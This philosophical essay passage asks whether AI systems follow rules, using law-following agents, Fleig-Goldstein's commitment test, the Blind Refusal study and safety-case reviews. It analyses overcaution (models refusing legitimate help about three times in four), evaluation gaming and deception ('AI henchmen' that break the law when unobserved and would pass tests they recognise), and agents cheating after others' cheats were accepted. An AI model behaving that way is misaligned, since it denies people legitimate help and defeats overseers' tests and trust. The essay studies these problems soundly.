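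The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues rests on a contrast close to the one between following a rule and merely conforming to it. They distinguish law-following agents from *AI henchmen*, which obey the law only when breaking it would cost their employer more than it gained. A henchman resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who cares about the law only because of the penalties. The alternative is what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting a rule as a standard for guiding and judging conduct. Both kinds of agent would file an honest tax return if an auditor were going to check the accounts, but a henchman would file a false one if that benefited its employer and nobody could find out.

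O'Keefe and colleagues say that designers need only make an agent *act* like someone who takes the internal point of view, whatever its mental state. A difference in how two agents would act unobserved is a difference in their dispositions, so the proposal doesn't require an agent to have any particular history, but it does require very good evidence of its dispositions. O'Keefe and colleagues would let people deploy an agent in high-stakes settings only after it reaches a minimum score in an evaluation of whether it follows the law, but a henchman that recognised the evaluation would have every reason to pass.

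### Deciding what to repair

Suppose a shop's refund agent turns away customers who have lost their receipts, although the shop's policy accepts a bank statement instead. The training examples may have applied the policy correctly, and the agent failed to learn that part of it. Or the people who wrote the examples may have misread the policy, and the agent learned exactly what they taught. More training on the same examples might fix the first problem, but it would reinforce the second. If the examples are wrong, the shop has to correct them and should also check every other model trained on them.

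The agent's answers might look the same whether it has malfunctioned or has correctly learned the wrong rule. Its weights would probably contain clues, but they might not settle the question. On the history view, for example, only one of the two identical networks needs repair. So anyone who has to repair a system has a reason to ask which of the two has happened.

A deflationist can accept all this advice. The shop can use the training record to predict what further training is likely to do, but that is causal information, and refusing the bank statement is a mistake under the shop's policy however it came about. This reply seems right, so the need to repair systems doesn't support the constitutive claim about the past. But an error rate isn't enough to guide repairs. An engineer who knew only that the agent wrongly refused 4 per cent of claims would know that something needed fixing, but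 not whether to change the examples, the training or the policy.

### Commitment as a capacity to adapt

The training record may be missing, or the company may not share it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, offers a test that doesn't require that record. He starts from the idea that people committed to a norm are prepared to criticise themselves when they fall short and to try to do better. He doubts that anyone will soon be able to read such attitudes from a model's internals, so he looks for a capacity that testers can observe.

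Fleig-Goldstein uses the term *meta-reflection* for the capacity to keep performing as well as one's constraints allow by changing strategy when they change. A constraint is any material fact that limits performance, such as hunger, a small memory or a misleading sentence in a prompt. The tester chooses a goal, tightens or loosens a constraint, and checks whether the system adopts the best strategy available. Fleig-Goldstein argues that having this capacity for a goal is necessary and sufficient for being committed to that goal.

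Commitments of this kind vary in strength. One vegan will eat meat if the restaurant has nothing else, another only when starving on an island, and a third would rather die. If F(x) is the set of constraints under which x fails, then x is more strongly committed than y when F(x) is a proper subset of F(y), meaning that y fails under every constraint that makes x fail, and under at least one other. This definition doesn't rank every pair, such as a vegan who gives in only to hunger and one who gives in only to embarrassment.

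Fleig-Goldstein thinks language models already have some limited commitments. Users could talk GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, into agreeing that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas its successor GPT-4 kept answering 6. He contrasts this with image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another elephant. (Newer models do better.) A generator could draw the first elephant and still be committed to drawing what the user asks for, but failing to improve after repeated correction is strong evidence against that commitment.

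The most useful part of the account concerns people who behave alike but follow different rules. Two castaways eat meat to survive. One thinks this is wrong but can't hold out, while the other's rule has always had an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein predicts that training in self-control would change what the first castaway does but not what the second does. Researchers could try something similar with AI agents that cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If giving the agents more time or a clearer way to report a faulty test stopped the cheating, this would be some evidence that they had been failing to follow a rule against cheating, rather than following a rule with an exception for accepted cheats.

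Treating a system and checking whether it then follows the rule would not be a conclusive test, because the treatment might change the rule instead of removing an obstacle to following it. Fleig-Goldstein suggests showing the first castaway documentaries about veganism to boost her motivation, but the same films might persuade the second that her exception was a mistake. From outside, the two changes could look identical. Similarly, teaching Smith to carry might help Smith to add, or it might replace one rule with another. The test gives good evidence about which description fits, but the tester still needs a reason to call a fact about the system an obstacle.

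Fleig-Goldstein sets a model's pre-training aside, much as one would test an adult's commitments without altering her upbringing. In effect, his view considers only a system's present state, since two systems with identical snapshots would do equally well under the same treatment. He also counts many things as commitments. He accepts that a toaster that ordered its own bread when the box was empty would have a weak commitment to making toast, that even a stream flowing around a rock might have something similar, and that someone who recycles only to deceive others is committed to recycling as a means. An AI henchman would then have a commitment to the law, but one that failed whenever it was sure it wouldn't be caught. To distinguish it from a law-following agent, testers would have to convince it that it wouldn't be caught.

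### The letter and the point of a rule

Seo and Thorson's *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* (2022) uses a story about the American playwright Jean Kerr to show that people who apply rules in new situations need to understand what the rules are for. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her three young sons not to go into the living room, use the guest towels or leave their bicycles on the front steps. They ate the daisies on the dining table. Someone who thought the boys had grasped the point of the list would have expected the flowers to survive, while someone who knew they were keeping to the list itself could have predicted that the flowers were in danger.

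The distinction between a system that responds to the point of a rule and one that responds only to its form is useful even to people who care only about conduct. Nobody can list all of a system's dispositions in advance, and we often predict its behaviour in an unlisted case by working out which rule it is applying. This holds even if, as a deflationist will say, what the boys would do with daisies is one more disposition.

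In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested something close to this, using a language model to write 1,290 requests for help in breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, the authority had no right to impose the rule, its content was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. In one case, a journalist wanted to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, or where the way of breaking it gave a separate reason to refuse.

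Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 versions of models from seven families, and another model classified the answers. The models gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of the cases with a defective rule or a good excuse, and in 4.2 per cent of the control cases. They therefore distinguished between the two to some extent, but they declined about three times in four when they arguably should have helped. The risk of spreading dangerous information explains only part of this, because the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the time when the researchers left out every case that called for such information.

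Models that refused less often did not necessarily judge better. Grok 4 helped in 58.0 per cent of the cases where the rule didn't deserve obedience, the highest figure, but also in 33.5 per cent of the control cases. The GPT-5.4 models helped in no more than 10.8 per cent of the cases with defective rules. Some models discussed what was wrong with a rule but still refused to help. The classifying model found such discussion in 56.5 per cent of refusals, which is probably too high, because human reviewers found that it gave the models too much credit. The figures describe early 2026, and these models have since had successors.

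Pattison and colleagues call blind refusal a moral error, but it is less clear that the models were misapplying the rule they had learned. Raters may have rewarded every refusal to help someone evade a rule, and the models learned that bad rule well. Or the models may have learned badly from raters who rewarded good judgement about which rules deserve respect. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but developers would need to respond differently to each. The results also raise a question for law-following agents, since an agent bound by the journalist's national law would have to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that they defend obedience to law mainly on the grounds that democratically made laws are legitimate, which does not support obeying that government's censors.

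Some philosophers draw on Wittgenstein to suggest how to teach a machine the point of an instruction. Developers often add an exception after each failure, or try to list everything the machine must preserve. For example, a mother could forbid eating daisies, and then tulips, but no such list can cover every case, and its items need interpreting too. These philosophers suggest letting a machine observe how people of different backgrounds carry out the same command in many settings. Trainers could also mark its attempts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory without saying why, and developers could build different models for groups who expect different things from the same words.

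Showing a learner a rule in use is good Wittgensteinian advice, and the variety of people and settings should help. Withholding explanations seems less wise, since an innocent reason for writing insecure code greatly changed the outcome of training on it. As their defenders admit, the proposals also give little guidance when a situation is so new that people have no settled way of applying the rule. Seo and Thorson add that for ethical rules there may be no agreed community whose practice could serve as the standard.

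### Who answers for a mistake

People who judge a system may also want to hold someone answerable for what it does. O'Keefe and colleagues insist that giving duties to AI agents would not excuse developers and users, who would be answerable for creating and directing a new kind of actor and for making sure it follows the law.

Fleig-Goldstein argues that whether an AI system could itself be answerable for a failure depends on what caused the failure. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because she is upset about work deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. A driver who is repeatedly drunk at the wheel should lose her licence, because she has shown that she can't be relied on to improve. He thinks we need to sort the failures of AI systems in the same way, and that our habits of judging people won't always help.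 We would throw away a pocket calculator that gave one wrong answer in a hundred, but it is harder to say how we should judge a language model with the same record.

This makes answerability depend on what a system can do, whereas Fenoglio makes it depend on a position among others who can challenge and penalise it. Both may matter, for different purposes. A model's ability to learn from correction is a good reason to trust it with more work. But a customer who was wrongly refused a refund still has to get her money from the shop, however well the model learns from correction.

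The past matters more directly when we divide responsibility among people. If the people who wrote the training examples misread the refund policy, they are at fault, along with anyone who should have checked their work. If the examples were correct and the developer released the agent without testing what it had learned, the developer is at fault. A deflationist about rules can agree, because responsibility here depends on what people did. Even a complete snapshot of the agent would not show that unless it happened to contain reliable records.

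### Safety beyond the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that companies, researchers and policymakers wrongly treat safety as a property of the model alone. They compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse. For example, someone might have a model write a polite email asking staff to open an attached invoice. The request doesn't show whether the attachment is an invoice or a virus, so the same email could be harmless or part of a crime.

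Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right as practical advice, and it is compatible with the original argument's main point, because changing a model can reduce a danger that arises only when someone uses the model in a certain way.

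Safety engineers have long assessed systems where they are used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety, which for a self-driving car depends on the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. They contrast it with "upstream" work on general properties of a model, such as whether it would explain how to make a bomb. Participants in a workshop for the US National Science Foundation also agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could do more harm in the home of someone who needs care, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025).

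A robot's spill can be more dangerous in one room than another while the robot follows the same rule in both, so a difference in danger does not show that the rule depends on the surroundings. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) comes closer to the older question about rules. It distinguishes safety, which belongs to a whole system and the people in it, from security, which means keeping a component inside boundaries that someone has set. A company can therefore enforce every boundary it drew and still run an unsafe system. On this account, "rogue" describes how far a model's behaviour is from a line that people drew, not a property of the model. If two companies drew different lines for copies of the same model, the same act could be rogue in one company and routine in the other, much as 135 is a mistake only by the standard of the calculator's users.

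### What an assessor needs besides the weights

Developers sometimes present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of one from Google DeepMind. The published case didn't make clear whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and safeguards. It covered use inside the company but didn't fully describe which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what supervision. The reviewers recommend that anyone assessing a safety case get a description of both the system and its surroundings.

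That description can go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update outside the application owner's control. Prompts, tools and users' ways of working also affect what the model does. An assessor therefore needs to know the conditions of use at the time of the assessment and any later changes to them.

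Evidence of correction is just as important. The refund shop could keep a log of each wrong refusal, who noticed it, what the engineers changed, and whether the agent made the same error again when the case was described differently. The log should also record whether the agent ever caught the error itself. These entries would help an assessor tell a slip from a settled policy and would show whether anyone was holding the agent to the shop's rule.

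European law now requires some of the relevant records. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep a technical file on how they trained and tested each model. The file must explain the main design choices, what the provider designed the model to optimise, where the data came from and how the provider selected it. Regulators can request the file, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The Act exempts many open-source models from this requirement. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, it has a separate list of required records, which includes the system's intended purpose and the arrangements for human oversight.

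On the history view, an assessor should ask about something close to what a company designed a model to optimise. But the file describes the data in general terms and need not include every example or rating, so it might not reveal that somebody had misread a refund policy. Even the complete set of examples is not always enough, as the experiments with owls and lists of numbers showed.

An assessor may also doubt that the records are true, and can check them by repeating part of the training. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the examples used in between, their order and the random choices the program made. The assessor reruns one interval from its starting weights and checks whether the result matches the weights saved at its end. Repeating all the training of a large model would be too expensive, so a false entry might go undetected in an interval that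 nobody checks. Different machines also round numbers slightly differently, so the assessor has to allow a small margin, and a few undeclared examples might change the weights by less than that margin.

Success would show that the recorded training *could* have produced the weights, but not that it did. If the laboratory with the misprinted table obtained the other laboratory's complete record and presented it as its own, every rerun would match, and so would the final weights. Developers can make such a substitution harder by depositing a digital fingerprint of each file with an outsider during training. A fingerprint proves that a file existed on a certain day, but not that the developer trained the model on it. To establish that, the assessor would need evidence from outside the file, such as the computing centre's logs or the word of people who were there.
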